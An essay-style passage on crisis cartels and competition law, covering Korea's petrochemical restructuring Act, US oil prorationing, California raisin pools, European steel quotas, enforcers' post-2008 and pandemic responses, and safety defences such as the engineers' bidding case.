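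A year later the National Assembly passed a special Act by 235 votes to 1, as Asia Business Daily's *Petrochemical Special Act Passes Plenary Session* reports. It took effect on April 21, 2026, and a similar Act for steel followed in June. The law firm Shin & Kim's *사업재편을 위한 공정거래법 특례의 주요 내용 및 시사점* (2026) sets out the three exceptions to competition law:

- The industry minister may approve five kinds of joint conduct: adjusting output, consulting on supply and demand, joint production or investment, joint purchasing, and joint research. The KFTC must consent, and has 30 days to reply. The conduct must be the minimum needed to overcome the crisis and bring large restructuring or efficiency gains.
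- Firms planning a restructuring may exchange figures on capacity, plant use and profit by product if they notify the KFTC 15 days in advance and share no more than necessary.
- The KFTC must finish reviewing a merger within 90 days instead of 120, provided the firms asked for a preliminary review at least 60 days before filing.

The power to approve output cuts is broadly worded and could cover an agreement that, like Japan's recession cartels, closes no plant. But Shin & Kim point out that the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) still conducts a real review of the harm to competition before consenting, so the exception's usefulness will depend on what the KFTC approves.

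So far the restructuring has mainly taken the form of mergers. The government wants the industry to cut 2.7 to 3.7 million tonnes of annual capacity for ethylene, the basic material for many plastics, according to Argus Media's *South Korea approves Hyundai Chemical, Lotte merger* (2026). The first project, at Daesan, combines plants of Lotte Chemical and HD Hyundai and will shut a 1.1-million-tonne plant (S&P Global, 2026). The second, at Yeosu, would idle another 1.39 million tonnes over three years (이, *여수 석유화학 1호 구조개편 승인…에틸렌 139만톤 감산*, 2026). Together they would come close to the lower end of the target.

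The KFTC cleared the Daesan merger in August 2026, subject to conditions lasting five years. The law firm BKL's *KFTC Conditionally Approves Daesan Petrochemical Restructuring* (2026) explains that the KFTC was concerned about two plastics for which the number of Korean suppliers would fall from four to three. The other suppliers were already running at 95% to 100% of capacity, so they could not replace supply that the merged company withdrew. Okazaki and colleagues had counted nearly full kilns as a success of the cement plan, but the KFTC also had reason to treat nearly full plants as a sign that customers would lack alternative suppliers.

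이 (2026), in *석화 구조조정 '대산 1호' 조건부 통과…NCC 통폐합, 경쟁제한 문턱 넘어*, reports that the merged company may not change its domestic prices for the two plastics by more than its export prices change, and must keep supplying every grade that Korean customers request. Export prices are a sensible benchmark because the company faces more competition abroad. The Japanese cement plan seems to have had no comparable protection for customers.

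The KFTC also had the industry's past in mind. BKL recounts that the KFTC fined seven producers about 54 billion won in 2007 for fixing the price of one of the same two plastics from 1994 to 2005, in a cartel that had begun during an earlier glut. *가격 공문 순서·낙찰사까지 맞췄다…석화업계 16조원대 담합 혐의* (송, 2026) reports that on October 1, 2026, prosecutors charged six petrochemical companies and 37 people with fixing the prices of eight other products between January 2021 and April 2026. The courts have not yet tried the case. If the charges are true, some companies were fixing prices while the government was preparing to let the industry share profit figures for each product. The rule on information exchange therefore looks like the riskiest of the three exceptions, because a notification does not by itself show the KFTC what the companies say to each other afterwards.

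The restructuring has also been slow. The companies have repeatedly postponed the launch of the merged Yeosu business, according to *여수 석화 구조조정 제자리걸음…1호는 지연, 2호는 안갯속* (2026) in the Korean business daily 이데일리. On November 23 the industry minister urged chief executives to finish their remaining restructuring talks by the end of the year (김, *"골든타임 놓치지 말아야"···김정관, 석유화학 사업재편 촉구*, 2026).

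## Government quotas in oil, raisins and European steel

Japan, West Germany and South Korea let firms agree on a cut if an authority approved it. A government can also set the quotas itself, as Oklahoma and Texas did for oil, California for raisins and the European Commission for steel. There may then be no agreement for competition law to ban, but the effect on buyers can be much the same as that of a cartel. In *Parker v. Brown*, Chief Justice Stone (1943) assumed that California's raisin programme would have broken the Sherman Act if private persons had organised it.

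### Oil from a shared reservoir

An oil reservoir often lies under land with many owners. Under the rule of capture, each owner may keep whatever comes up through wells on their own land, including oil that has flowed there from under a neighbour's, so whoever pumps faster gets more. But the oil rises because natural gas in the reservoir pushes it up. If the wells run at full flow, the gas soon escapes and much of the oil stays underground.

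Suppose two companies have equally good wells in one reservoir. The table gives the oil each recovers over the life of the field, in thousands of barrels.

| | B pumps slowly | B pumps fast |
|---|---|---|
| A pumps slowly | A 500, B 500 | A 200, B 600 |
| A pumps fast | A 600, B 200 | A 300, B 300 |

Company A gets 100 more by pumping fast whatever company B does, and B is in the same position. Both pump fast, so together they recover 600 instead of 1,000. Limiting how fast both can pump would leave them better off and eventually give buyers more oil. This is a much stronger argument for a quota than an industry's distress, because closing slaughterhouses in a distressed beef industry doesn't increase the supply of beef.

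Oklahoma banned wasteful oil production in 1915 and later enforced the ban by prorationing, which divides a limited output among all the wells in a field. The US Supreme Court described the system in *Champlin Refining* (1932). Agents of the state's Corporation Commission measured how much each well could produce. After a hearing, the commission estimated demand for the field's oil and set each well's quota, called its allowable, at the same percentage of its potential output.

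In June 1931 the 746 wells in the Oklahoma City field could produce about 3 million barrels a day, but the pipelines could carry only 316,000. Champlin, a refining company with nine wells there, had a quota of only about 6% of their potential. It argued that it could pump more without waste because it had its own refinery, steel storage tanks and filling stations. The Court answered that Champlin would still use up the gas pressure and force its neighbours to pump in self-defence. Many of them had no pipeline or proper storage, so their oil would have ended up in open pits.

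Champlin also claimed that the state was really regulating prices. The Court disagreed, because the commission had always allowed enough production to meet the full market demand and the price had fallen from over $2 a barrel to 35 cents. The Court's first reason is not very convincing, since demand depends on the price. If buyers want 300,000 barrels at 35 cents and 400,000 at 25 cents, a commission that limits output to 300,000 is keeping the price at 35 cents. The long fall in prices may only show that Oklahoma could not control a national market.

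The quotas didn't stop companies from drilling too many wells either. Suppose buyers want 300,000 barrels a day from a field that could produce 3 million, so each well may produce 10% of its potential. A company with a potential of 40,000 barrels may then produce 4,000. If it drills enough new wells to double its potential, the percentage drops only to 9.9%, and the company may produce about 7,900 barrels, with almost all of the increase taken from its neighbours' quotas. The Oklahoma City field's potential kept rising quickly while demand for its oil hardly grew.

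*Champlin* was a constitutional case, and the Court did not discuss the Sherman Act. It upheld the quotas but struck down a penalty that let a receiver take over a producer's wells, because the statute's definition of waste was too vague to support punishment.

After the ruling, *Time* reported that oil executives expected other states to follow Oklahoma. Texas regulates oil through its Railroad Commission. By 1940 the courts regarded the constitutionality of the Texas system as settled, but its formulas for dividing output had produced "a brood of litigation", the US Supreme Court wrote in *Railroad Commission of Texas v. Rowan & Nichols Oil Co*.

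A state could not easily police its quotas once the oil had crossed its border. The National Industrial Recovery Act had let the President ban interstate shipments of "hot oil", meaning oil produced above state limits, but the Supreme Court struck down that power in January 1935. Congress replaced it the next month with the Connally Act, which imposed the ban directly. Each state still decided how much its wells could produce, and the federal government banned shipment of the excess across state lines. The new ban took effect just as the companies in *Socony* began buying up gasoline.

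Texas let most wells produce at their full allowable rate from 1972, when demand had caught up with capacity. In the spring of 2020 the pandemic lowered oil prices, and two shale producers, Pioneer and Parsley, asked the Texas Railroad Commission to order production cuts. The commissioners discussed a reduction of 20%. ExxonMobil and others objected, and in May the commission dismissed the request by two to one. Asking a government to restrict competition is generally lawful under American antitrust law, but after the commission refused, the producers could not lawfully agree on the same 20% cut among themselves. Pioneer is now a defendant in the shale oil litigation.

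### California's raisin pools

Almost all the raisins that Americans ate, and nearly half the world's crop, came from one part of California. The price reached $235 a ton in 1921 and growers planted many more vines. In most of the following years they got only $40 to $60. Under a state law of 1933, they could have a marketing programme imposed on the whole zone:

1. Ten growers petitioned a state commission made up of the Director of Agriculture and eight members whom the governor appointed.
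2. After a public hearing, the commission had to find that a programme would prevent waste without giving growers unreasonable profits.
3. The Director chose a committee, mostly from the growers' nominees, to draft the programme. The commission held another hearing and could change the draft.
4. The programme took effect if 65% of the growers, owning 51% of the acreage, consented. It then bound the rest too.

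For the 1940 crop, a grower could sell only 30% of good-quality raisins freely. Half the crop went into a "stabilization pool", which the committee could sell only at or above the market price. At least 20% went into a surplus pool, mainly for by-products. Growers who sold without permission risked a fine or prison.

Growers earned more under the programme while selling less of their crop freely. At the pre-season price of $45 a ton, a grower's ten tons would have brought in $450. Under the programme the price rose to at least $55, so the same grower received $165 for the three tons sold freely, less $7.50 in fees. The committee also paid advances of $50 to $55 a ton on the five tons in the stabilization pool and half that rate on the two tons in the surplus pool. The grower therefore had between $457.50 and $487.50 before any further payment from the pools. A federal agency lent the zone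 more than $5 million against the pooled raisins.

Porter Brown, who grew and packed raisins, had already contracted to sell more than 760 tons of the 1940 crop and sued to stop the programme. Officials of the federal Department of Agriculture had helped draft the programme, but the Justice Department's lawyers told the Supreme Court that it violated the Sherman Act.

Stone rejected the Sherman Act claim because Congress had aimed the Act at private persons and companies, and nothing in its wording or history suggested that Congress meant it to restrain a state. Growers had proposed the programme and voted on it, but the state had adopted it and enforced it with criminal penalties. Stone treated the growers' vote as a condition the state had attached to its own regulation, rather than as an agreement by which the majority bound the minority.

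But he added that a state cannot give private parties immunity simply by authorising them to break the Sherman Act or declaring their conduct lawful.

State action immunity does not depend on any benefit to buyers. About 95% of the raisins left California, so most of the buyers who paid the higher price could not vote there. The case for leaving such programmes alone rests mainly on respect for state government rather than on any finding that they are good economic policy.

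### The two conditions since *Midcal*

After *Parker*, courts had to decide when a restraint was the state's own. The Supreme Court set out two conditions in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). The state must have clearly expressed a policy of replacing competition in the field, and it must actively supervise any private parties who carry out that policy.

The case concerned a California law that required wine producers to file resale prices with the state and banned wholesalers from charging less. Midcal, a wholesaler, had sold 27 cases below the filed prices. The law stated the policy clearly enough, but the state neither set the prices nor checked whether they were reasonable, so the scheme failed the second condition. The Court called California's role a "gauzy cloak" over private price-fixing.

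*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) applied the second condition to a state agency. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When beauticians and others began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop. The Court held that an agency needs active supervision if people who work in the market it regulates control its decisions. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, must be able to veto or change it, and may not be active in the same market. It is not enough that the state could have intervened.

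Suppose a state law tells cement makers to cut capacity by a fifth and lets a board of cement executives choose which plants to cut. The law meets the first condition, but it meets the second only if an official with no stake in cement reviews the board's decision and can change it, rather than just keeping a copy.

The raisin programme would probably pass, since the state commission held hearings and could rewrite the committee's draft. Oklahoma's oil quotas are a slightly harder case, because producers paid the umpires who measured the wells and kept the records, the legislature having provided no money for this work. But the commission itself issued the orders, and the Court found no evidence of favouritism.

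These conditions apply to the states. Federal quotas rest on Acts of Congress, and Congress can make exceptions to the Sherman Act, but the quotas must still comply with the Constitution. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a federal raisin programme dating from 1949. Each year a committee of growers and packers proposed what share of the crop growers should hand over to a reserve, and the government ordered it. The share was 47% in one disputed year and 30% in the next. The government could sell the reserve abroad or give it away. Growers received any sale proceeds left after expenses, which were less than their production costs in the first year and nothing in the second.

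Marvin and Laura Horne, who grew and packed raisins, refused to hand over raisins for the reserve. The government demanded about $480,000 for the missing raisins and a penalty of about $200,000. The Supreme Court held that when the government takes ownership of raisins, it takes property and must pay for it. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that a limit on sales might cost a grower just as much, but treated it as a different kind of restriction. Governments can therefore still use sales quotas, but a reserve like the 1949 one has become much more expensive. The ruling did not bring the programme under the Sherman Act.

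### Why European steelmakers lost their voluntary system

The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had its own treaty, which banned cartels in Article 65. Article 58 gave the European Commission an unusual power to set output. The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (EUR-Lex) allowed this only after a fall in demand, a "manifest crisis" and a finding that indirect measures were not enough. The Commission had to consult a committee and get the assent of the Council of member states' ministers. It then had to set quotas fairly, using studies made jointly with the companies.

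The treaty also let the Commission charge a levy on steel that a company produced above a reference level, and use the money to support companies producing less than planned. The Irish beef scheme had a similar levy, but the processors designed it themselves.

The Commission first tried voluntary limits. From January 1977, each company individually promised the Commission to keep its deliveries near a suggested level, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 18 July 1990* (1990). Minimum prices and limits on imports followed. Sáez-García and Díaz-Morlán (2021), in *Industrial policy and competition policy*, describe the result as a crisis cartel approved by the Commission. The cartel may have supported prices, but it did not remove the surplus capacity.

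The system broke down in 1980. Demand fell sharply in the third quarter, and a price war that year cut steel prices by more than 30%, leaving producers with an average loss of about $55 a ton, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *West German steel industry bows to limits on production*. The Commission proposed tighter voluntary limits. The British minister Norman Tebbit told Parliament that most producers were willing to accept them but some German and Italian companies were not, and that the producers no longer trusted each other (Hansard, 1981). An opposition speaker said that some had been cheating on the old limits. The Commission could not fine companies for breaking voluntary limits.

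The German government strongly opposed compulsory quotas but gave way after three meetings of the Council. On 31 October 1980 the Commission declared a manifest crisis and imposed the quotas.

### How the Commission calculated a steel quota

The first quotas applied to companies that produced more than 6,000 tonnes a quarter. The Commission based them on each company's past output, by a method that Reischl (1981), in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Reischl*, explains. For each month of the quarter, it looked up the same month in the period from July 1977 to June 1980 and chose the year in which the company had produced the most rolled steel. A company's figures for the last quarter might look like this, in thousands of tonnes:

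| | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 | Best year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 100 | 110 | 105 | 110 |
| November | 95 | 105 | 120 | 120 |
| December | 90 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

The company's reference production was 110 + 120 + 100 = 330. The Commission then subtracted a percentage, which varied by product. At 20%, the company could produce 264. It also could not deliver a larger share of its output within the Community than it had in the reference period. If that share was 75%, it could sell at most 198 there. Without this second limit, it could have met its quota by cutting exports and kept oversupplying the Community market.

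Because the quotas followed past output, an efficient company could not easily take business from an inefficient one. The Commission made some exceptions. The German company Krupp, for example, asked for a larger quota after starting up a new furnace. The Commission refused at first, because Krupp's capacity had risen by only 9.35% in 1980, but agreed for the next quarter, when the rise reached 16.98%. The larger quota was fair to Krupp, which had reported its investment to the Commission in advance, but it also rewarded expansion in an industry that had far too much capacity.

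Companies could later transfer quotas to each other after telling the Commission, as the European Court of Justice's *Cockerill-Sambre v Commission* (1987) explains. That at least let production move to better plants.

The usual fine was 75 ecus for each tonne over the quota. One producer challenged this rule before the European Court of Justice as too automatic. A company that expected to be caught would gain from exceeding its quota only if it earned more than 75 ecus on each extra tonne. By February 1983 the Commission had fined 18 companies for exceeding their quotas, according to Hansard (1983). Eleven were Italian, but the German company Klöckner owed 33.4 million of the roughly 45.6 million ecus in fines, equivalent to about 445,000 excess tonnes at the usual rate.

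### What happened to capacity and prices

The quotas were meant to hold Community output in the last quarter of 1980 about 14% below its level a year earlier. They lasted until 1988, though the products they covered changed. *The Steel Crisis in the United States and the European Community* (Tarr, 1988) has figures that allow a comparison with the American industry, which was also protected from imports but had no production quotas.

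| | European Community, 1980 | European Community, 1984 | United States, 1980 | United States, 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (million tonnes) | 202.5 | 172.9 | 153.7 | 135.3 |
| Output (million tonnes) | 127.7 | 119.3 | 101.5 | 83.9 |
| Share of capacity in use | 63% | 69% | 66% | 62% |
| Workers (thousands) | 598 | 446 | 399 | 236 |

European steel capacity fell by 15% and American capacity by 12%. The difference is small, especially as European governments were also paying for closures and redundancies. But American output fell much further, so Europe came closer to matching capacity to demand. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the quotas, because the two industries differed in other ways.

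Conditions on state aid probably did more to close plants than the quotas, which let companies keep idle mills. In June 1981 the ministers provisionally agreed to phase out aid and to link it to cuts in capacity (Hansard, 1981). Two years later the Commission demanded that at least 26.7 million tonnes of finished-steel capacity be removed, almost a fifth of the total (NZPA-Reuter, *E.E.C. steel cuts ordered*). Sáez-García and Díaz-Morlán regard the rules on aid as the fundamental part of the restructuring. By Tarr's figures, capacity fell unevenly from 1980 to 1984, by 23% in Germany and 5% in Italy, although Italy's industry was more heavily subsidised.

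There is less evidence on prices. Tebbit saw some signs of recovery in January 1981, but prices were then rising from the bottom of a price war. The European Commission later described low prices as lasting until 1986, after more than five years of quotas. Prices might have been lower without the quotas, but minimum prices and import limits also supported them, so the effect of the quotas is hard to isolate.

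### Who decides, who checks and who can object

Producers had a good deal of influence over all three systems, but a public body made the final decision. Raisin growers nominated the committee, oil companies paid the umpires, and the Commission consulted the steel associations. One Italian steelmaker complained that the Commission had adopted none of the Italian industry's proposals. A second *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Reischl* (1981) answered that the treaty gave producers a right to be consulted, not to decide.

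The public body also had to check compliance without relying only on the producers' reports. The Commission sent auditors and engineers into steelworks, but some of the engineers worked for competing companies. The Italian steelmaker at first refused to let them in because it feared for its business secrets. Its fear was reasonable, since an inspector from a competitor can learn the information a cartel would want.

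A producer who disagreed could take the public body to court. Champlin lost in 1932, but the Supreme Court left it free to sue again if conditions changed. Buyers had fewer ways to object, and a government quota can leave them worse off. But the limits were public, and voters or other governments could press for their removal. Under Article 58, if the Commission proposed ending the steel quotas, only a unanimous Council could keep them.

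The makers of cold-rolled stainless steel operated without these checks. The Commission never applied the compulsory quotas to their product, so in May 1986 eleven companies signed a private agreement. It gave each a share of the market and fined any that exceeded it by more than a small margin, initially 125 ecus a tonne and later 250. All eleven raised prices on the day it took effect. They later extended it to 1989, although demand was booming by 1987. The agreement required no company to close capacity. When British Steel contested one of the fines, it argued that if it had not supplied the steel, the customer would have run short and might have complained to the Commission.

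The chairman of British Steel told a vice-president of the Commission about the agreement soon after the companies signed it. The companies argued that officials knew, and that the steel crisis had in any case suspended the ban on cartels. The European Commission rejected both arguments in 1990. Officials had not authorised the agreement merely by knowing about it, and the companies had never applied for authorisation. Encouraging each company to promise restraint to the Commission did not entitle the companies to make promises to one another. The oil companies in *Socony* had received much the same answer fifty years earlier.

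The Commission set the Community producers' fines well below the usual level because it accepted that it might have confused steelmakers about the law by asking them to make some agreements on other products.

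## How enforcers answered pleas for crisis cartels after 2008

When the recession began in 2008, companies again asked for permission to limit supply together. Smits, who was chief legal counsel of the Dutch competition authority, recalls that some practitioners were predicting the end of competition law by the end of that year, because the European Commission was letting governments rescue banks on a huge scale. In practice, governments helped companies mainly with public money, and authorities kept refusing agreements among competitors. Crisis cartels were one of the two main subjects at the OECD's Global Forum on Competition in February 2011, attended by about 300 people from 90 delegations. None of the recent proposals discussed there had led to an exemption, according to the OECD-Korea Policy Centre's newsletter *Competition Policy in Asia* (2011).

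The crisis made enforcement stricter in some of the worst-hit countries. As a condition of their rescue loans from the EU and the International Monetary Fund, Greece, where the fish farmers were based, had to make its competition authority more independent, and Ireland, where the beef processors were based, had to provide for penalties that were a stronger deterrent.

### Barges, offices and sea bream

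In 2010, Dutch barge operators wanted to lay up part of their fleet until trade recovered, so that freight rates would stay high enough for them to keep operating. Their crisis committee gave the Dutch competition authority an economic analysis according to which prices would fall. This is hard to reconcile with the plan's aim of keeping rates up, and the authority's economists criticised the analysis. The authority gave a negative opinion. The plan failed even on the older European view that a joint cut is defensible if the overcapacity is structural, because the committee had not tried to remove any barges permanently. When new plans surfaced in the industry, the responsible minister told parliament in February 2013 that crisis cartels were acceptable only for structural overcapacity, and only if they were necessary, proportionate and good for consumers.

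A Dutch plan to demolish empty offices was a better candidate. In June 2012 property owners, banks and public authorities agreed to set up regional demolition funds, which owners would finance through a levy on their office space. One minister signed the agreement and another had approved the funds. The authority heard of the plan only when journalists asked about it.

The office levy was better designed than the one in the Irish beef scheme, which charged processors more for each animal above their usual volume. At €2 per square metre, for example, an owner with 10,000 square metres would owe €20,000 whether the building was full or empty. The owner would owe no more after letting another floor, but less after demolishing one. However, the plan's stated aims included higher rents, and the banks promised to avoid, where possible, financing projects that would add to the total stock, which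 would have protected existing owners from newcomers. The plan was also meant to make room for new offices, which is odd because the market already had too many.

After the press coverage, the parties added that the funds must comply with competition law. The authority never ruled on the plan as a whole and said it would examine any fund in its regional market. By early 2013 municipalities were pulling out, partly because critics had attacked the plan as self-serving.

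The Greek authority did rule on the fish farmers' case. The farmers argued that their limits would last only six months and would help more companies survive, leaving consumers with more choice later. They also thought that very low prices made buyers suspect the fish was bad. The authority found too little evidence for any of this, and considered the weekly exchange of prices and sales unlawful in itself. The five fines totalled about €678,000, based on the figures in Vitzilaiou's account.

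Some pleas failed because the crisis was less severe than the companies claimed. Taiwan's synthetic-fibre makers asked in 1998 for permission to cut output together. The authority found that sales were still growing and stocks had not risen much, so each company could adjust its output alone. *出席 2011 年 2 月經濟合作發展組織(OECD)「競爭委員會」及「全球競爭論壇」會議報告* (孫, 劉 and 曹, 2011), the Taiwanese delegates' report on the 2011 meeting, describes the case. In an American merger case, a company that had agreed to sell its flight-support business at Indianapolis airport asked in 2009 for more time, saying that the financial crisis had destroyed the market for such businesses. At least two bidders had already made offers, and the court refused the request.

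### What the delegations said in 2011

The United States rejected these pleas most firmly. Its submission to the OECD said that its refusal to make allowances for downturns dated back to the 1930s. The submission quoted a 2009 speech by Christine Varney, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said that that decade's recovery codes had restricted output, raised prices and reduced what consumers could buy. She concluded that nothing adequately replaces a competitive market, especially in hard times, and that a government's response to a crisis must include vigorous antitrust enforcement.

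The evidence on the codes supports Varney's claim about output, but the codes also raised wages and covered most of American industry. That makes them better evidence against suspending competition law across an economy than against letting five foundries close by agreement.

In 2009, witnesses from the American newspaper industry asked Congress to exempt all newspaper mergers and joint ventures from antitrust law. The Justice Department opposed the idea, saying that existing law already allowed many ways to cut costs and that the failing-firm defence might cover some mergers.

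The European Commission did not rule out exempting agreements between companies to reduce structural overcapacity, but indicated they were unlikely to meet all four conditions of Article 101(3).

Some Asian delegations described laws that were more permissive on paper. South Korea could permit a recession cartel if demand had long been far below supply, prices had long been below average cost, many companies were struggling to stay in business, and their own efforts to rationalise had failed. This test was close to Japan's old one for recession cartels, and neither required anyone to close a plant. But Korea had little enthusiasm for using it. Its delegates told another session that week that a cartel could be justified only if it were the sole way to make an industry more efficient, and that there was no historical evidence of this.

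Korea considered exempting some cartels to help its economy recover, according to Mondaq's *Korea considers antitrust exemptions for certain cartels to assist economic recovery*. The article warned that an exemption would protect companies only under Korean law, so those selling the same products in the United States could still be prosecuted there.

Frédéric Jenny, who chaired the OECD's Competition Committee, presented the most sympathetic example at the forum, which was coffee. When severe cold cut Brazil's crop by a quarter in 1975, prices soared and growers planted more trees, which take three to five years to grow. Prices fell again in 1980. Under a 1962 agreement, producing countries limited their exports and the customs services of importing countries checked the quotas. According to the report by 孫 and colleagues, this raised and steadied the price until the United States stopped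 cooperating in 1989. Small farmers in very poor countries depended on that income. But governments set these quotas with the consent of the buyers' governments, so the case supports public regulation of a volatile crop more than it supports private cartels.

The clearest dissent came from outside the agencies, from Vitzilaiou, who argued that in a recession as deep as Greece's, nobody could assume that the market would clear even a cyclical surplus. The usual alternatives had faults too, since Greece could not afford subsidies and a merger removes a competitor for good. She wanted authorities to look at what a crisis cartel actually did. This is reasonable for a scheme that closes plants, but less so for one like the fish farmers', in which competitors agreed on prices every week.

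The delegations agreed that cartels were not a suitable answer to a crisis. They accepted that an exemption might be justified in theory, but thought an industry would hardly ever meet the conditions. According to the OECD's summary of its 2011 publication, any cartel a government exempts should have a fixed end date and be reviewed against criteria set in advance.

### Slower exit and lasting collusion

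The enforcers gave two main economic reasons. They thought that a cartel would keep surplus capacity in the market, and that companies once allowed to collude would go on colluding without permission.

The economist Simon Evenett, who wrote the forum's background paper, had reviewed the history of crisis cartels in OECD countries. He reported that when these cartels raised prices, nobody had tried to estimate either the harm to buyers or the benefits. He also noted that where foreign competition was strong, the companies usually took steps to keep imports out first.

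The first reason is convincing against cartels that limit output, such as the recession cartels of Japan's cement makers, but less convincing against agreements to close plants, such as the later Japanese scrapping plans. It is therefore a strong objection to the barge and sea bream plans, but a very weak one to the demolition of offices.

The delegations' preferred alternatives don't fit this reason very well either. They recommended mergers, which can close plants, but they also recommended direct subsidies to help businesses survive, which prolong a war of attrition. A government worried about slow exit should be as wary of subsidies as of cartels.

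On the second reason, the newsletter of the OECD-Korea Policy Centre mentions a fear of creating "a cartel culture". The Hawaiian airlines are probably the best evidence, since their fares stayed high after their immunity expired. The Korean plastics cartel, which began during a glut and outlasted it, is another example. These are only two cases, though, and authorities are more likely to hear about cartels that last than those that dissolve when demand recovers.

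The American submission offered a theory of why slumps might encourage collusion. When demand is low, a company gains less by secretly undercutting its partners, so it has less reason to cheat. The theory leaves out idle capacity, which lets a company serve the customers it wins by cheating.

The Justice Department saw no change in the kinds of cartels that companies formed. It filed 72 criminal cases in fiscal year 2009 and 60 in 2010. These counts are weak evidence of the recession's effect, however, because cartels often run for years before anyone discovers them.

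### A crisis can reduce the fine

Authorities were more willing to consider a company's finances when they set a fine. The OECD delegations suggested that if the normal fine would destroy a business, the authority should still enforce the law but impose a lower fine or a different penalty. The European Commission's fining guidelines allow for inability to pay, as American sentencing rules do, but the European test is strict. The company must show that the fine would irretrievably jeopardise its viability and make its assets lose all their value, and losses alone are not enough.

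French courts also had to decide whether a crisis in the whole industry should count when setting fines. In January 2010 the Paris court of appeal ruled that the fines on a steel cartel had not taken enough account of the crisis. But in March 2011, as Smits recounts, France's supreme court held in a case about temporary-staffing agencies that a court could consider whether a particular company was able to pay, but not the general state of its industry.

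The supreme court's rule makes more sense. Suppose two cartel members each face a fine of €50 million, and one can pay only €20 million. A 40% discount for the whole industry lowers both fines to €30 million. The weak company still can't pay, and the healthy one saves €20 million for no good reason. Reducing only the weak company's fine solves the problem and weakens deterrence less.

Even reducing fines for companies that can't pay them weakens deterrence. If a cartel would earn a company €10 million and the chance of a €50 million fine is one in four, the expected fine is €12.5 million and the company should stay out. If the company knows that the authority will settle for €20 million, the expected fine is only €5 million. The companies with the strongest motive to join a crisis cartel then have the least to fear from a fine. Prison sentences for executives avoid this problem because they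 don't depend on the company's ability to pay.

Kokkoris thought the European and American authorities were lenient on fines for this reason. The leniency reduced only what the companies paid, and their agreements remained unlawful.

### Shortages in 2020

The requests were different during the pandemic, when hospitals could not get enough masks and gowns. Authorities quickly allowed competitors to work together to supply them. ICN's *Horizontal Cooperation and Crisis Cartels at times of COVID-19* (2022), an interim report by an international network of competition authorities, lists statements or guidelines from 33 jurisdictions. Under the European and Italian guidelines, companies could coordinate the transport of raw materials, work out which medicines were running short and increase production together.

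Cooperation between companies had to respond to the pandemic, go no further than necessary and end with the emergency. Agreements to fix prices or reduce output were typically still prohibited, and the European Commission required projects to be designed to increase output. New Zealand wanted companies to review regularly whether they still needed to cooperate.

Information sharing was the hardest part to control. If ten mask makers learn who has spare machines, they can move fabric to where it is needed, but they can also see that nobody can undercut them. Authorities therefore preferred companies to share totals through an independent third party. Those in Italy and New Zealand were prepared to accept more detailed exchanges where strictly necessary.

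The European Commission also counted encouragement from a public authority in a project's favour. The Greek fish farmers had their minister's support too, but buyers of sea bream had nothing to gain from paying more for less fish, whereas hospitals short of masks benefit when manufacturers produce more.

Germany went somewhat further. Its car industry asked to coordinate the restart of its supply chains, because one missing supplier can hold up everyone else. The authority agreed, provided each supplier remained free to decide whether to restart and did not have to meet a set volume. According to the OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on the Role of Competition Policy* (2023), which covers a December 2020 meeting, the German delegates conceded that they would probably not have responded the same way without the crisis.

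In *Corona Crisis Cartels*, Schinkel and d'Ailly (2020) saw little reason to expect cooperation among rivals to produce more protective equipment, and thought the authorities had weakened their own standing just before a wave of consolidation. Their doubt about supply is reasonable, because a company that can sell every mask it makes already has a reason to make more. Cooperation should help only where companies lack parts or information that others have. An American law of 2006 had already given limited immunity to meetings about pandemic products, and by early 2011 it had been potentially relevant to just one study group.

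Enforcers were less receptive to companies that wanted to cut supply. Texas regulators dismissed the request for oil quotas in May 2020. At the December meeting, the OECD's Secretariat urged "extreme caution" about crisis cartels. It would consider one only if the market's competitive structure would deteriorate more without the agreement than with it. For example, if a slump would ruin three of five companies and an agreement would save two of them, customers might be better off with the agreement. However, an authority would have to forecast which companies would fail. The Secretariat also pointed out that companies in a market likely to recover can often shrink and become competitive again.

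This remained the general attitude. The OECD (2025) surveyed 37 countries and the EU in 2024 and found that exemptions from cartel law were minimal, and that the few authorities still using them had used them less over the previous five years. South Korea went against this trend by passing its petrochemical Act at the end of 2025.

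## When the stated reason for a cut is safety or public welfare

Competitors have also agreed to limit competition for reasons other than their own losses, such as safer bridges, better legal representation for the poor, more cage space for hens and cleaner air. American courts almost never weigh such reasons against the loss of competition. European authorities do, but they mainly count benefits to the parties' own customers.

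### Engineers who refused to compete on price

From 1964, the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics banned competitive bidding. A client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before the two could discuss a fee. If a client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw. The government sued in 1972.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public. It said that an engineer who won a job with the lowest bid would be tempted to spend less time on design, which could make the building wasteful or dangerous. The trial judge made no finding on whether this had ever happened, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that no such finding was necessary.

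In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States, the Supreme Court did not deny that price competition could put safety at risk. A client may decide that safety matters more than a low fee, and an engineer acting alone may refuse to quote a price. Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers in much the way the Society wanted. But the engineers could not jointly impose that choice on every client. Their safety defence also weakened their case, because the Society's ban on competitive bidding could make buildings safer only by keeping fees up.

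The Court called the Society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that the rule of reason covers only an agreement's effect on competition, not whether competition is good for the public. Congress had already decided that competition generally produces better and safer goods as well as cheaper ones. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people if badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would come close to repealing the Act.

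The ruling left a little room for safety rules. The Society could ask for permission to adopt a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. A footnote also mentions that courts had upheld safety-related limits on how a product is sold, provided these had no anticompetitive effect, a condition that almost any joint cut in output would fail.

### Lawyers who stopped taking cases

In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., earned most of their income by defending people who could not afford a lawyer. The city paid them at most $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. The mayor sympathised but said there was no money for a rise, so the lawyers agreed to take no new cases from September 6. About 90% of them complied. Within ten days officials feared that the criminal courts would collapse, and the city raised the rate to $35. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) estimated that the boycott cost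 $4 million to $5 million a year, about as much as the city had paid these lawyers in 1982.

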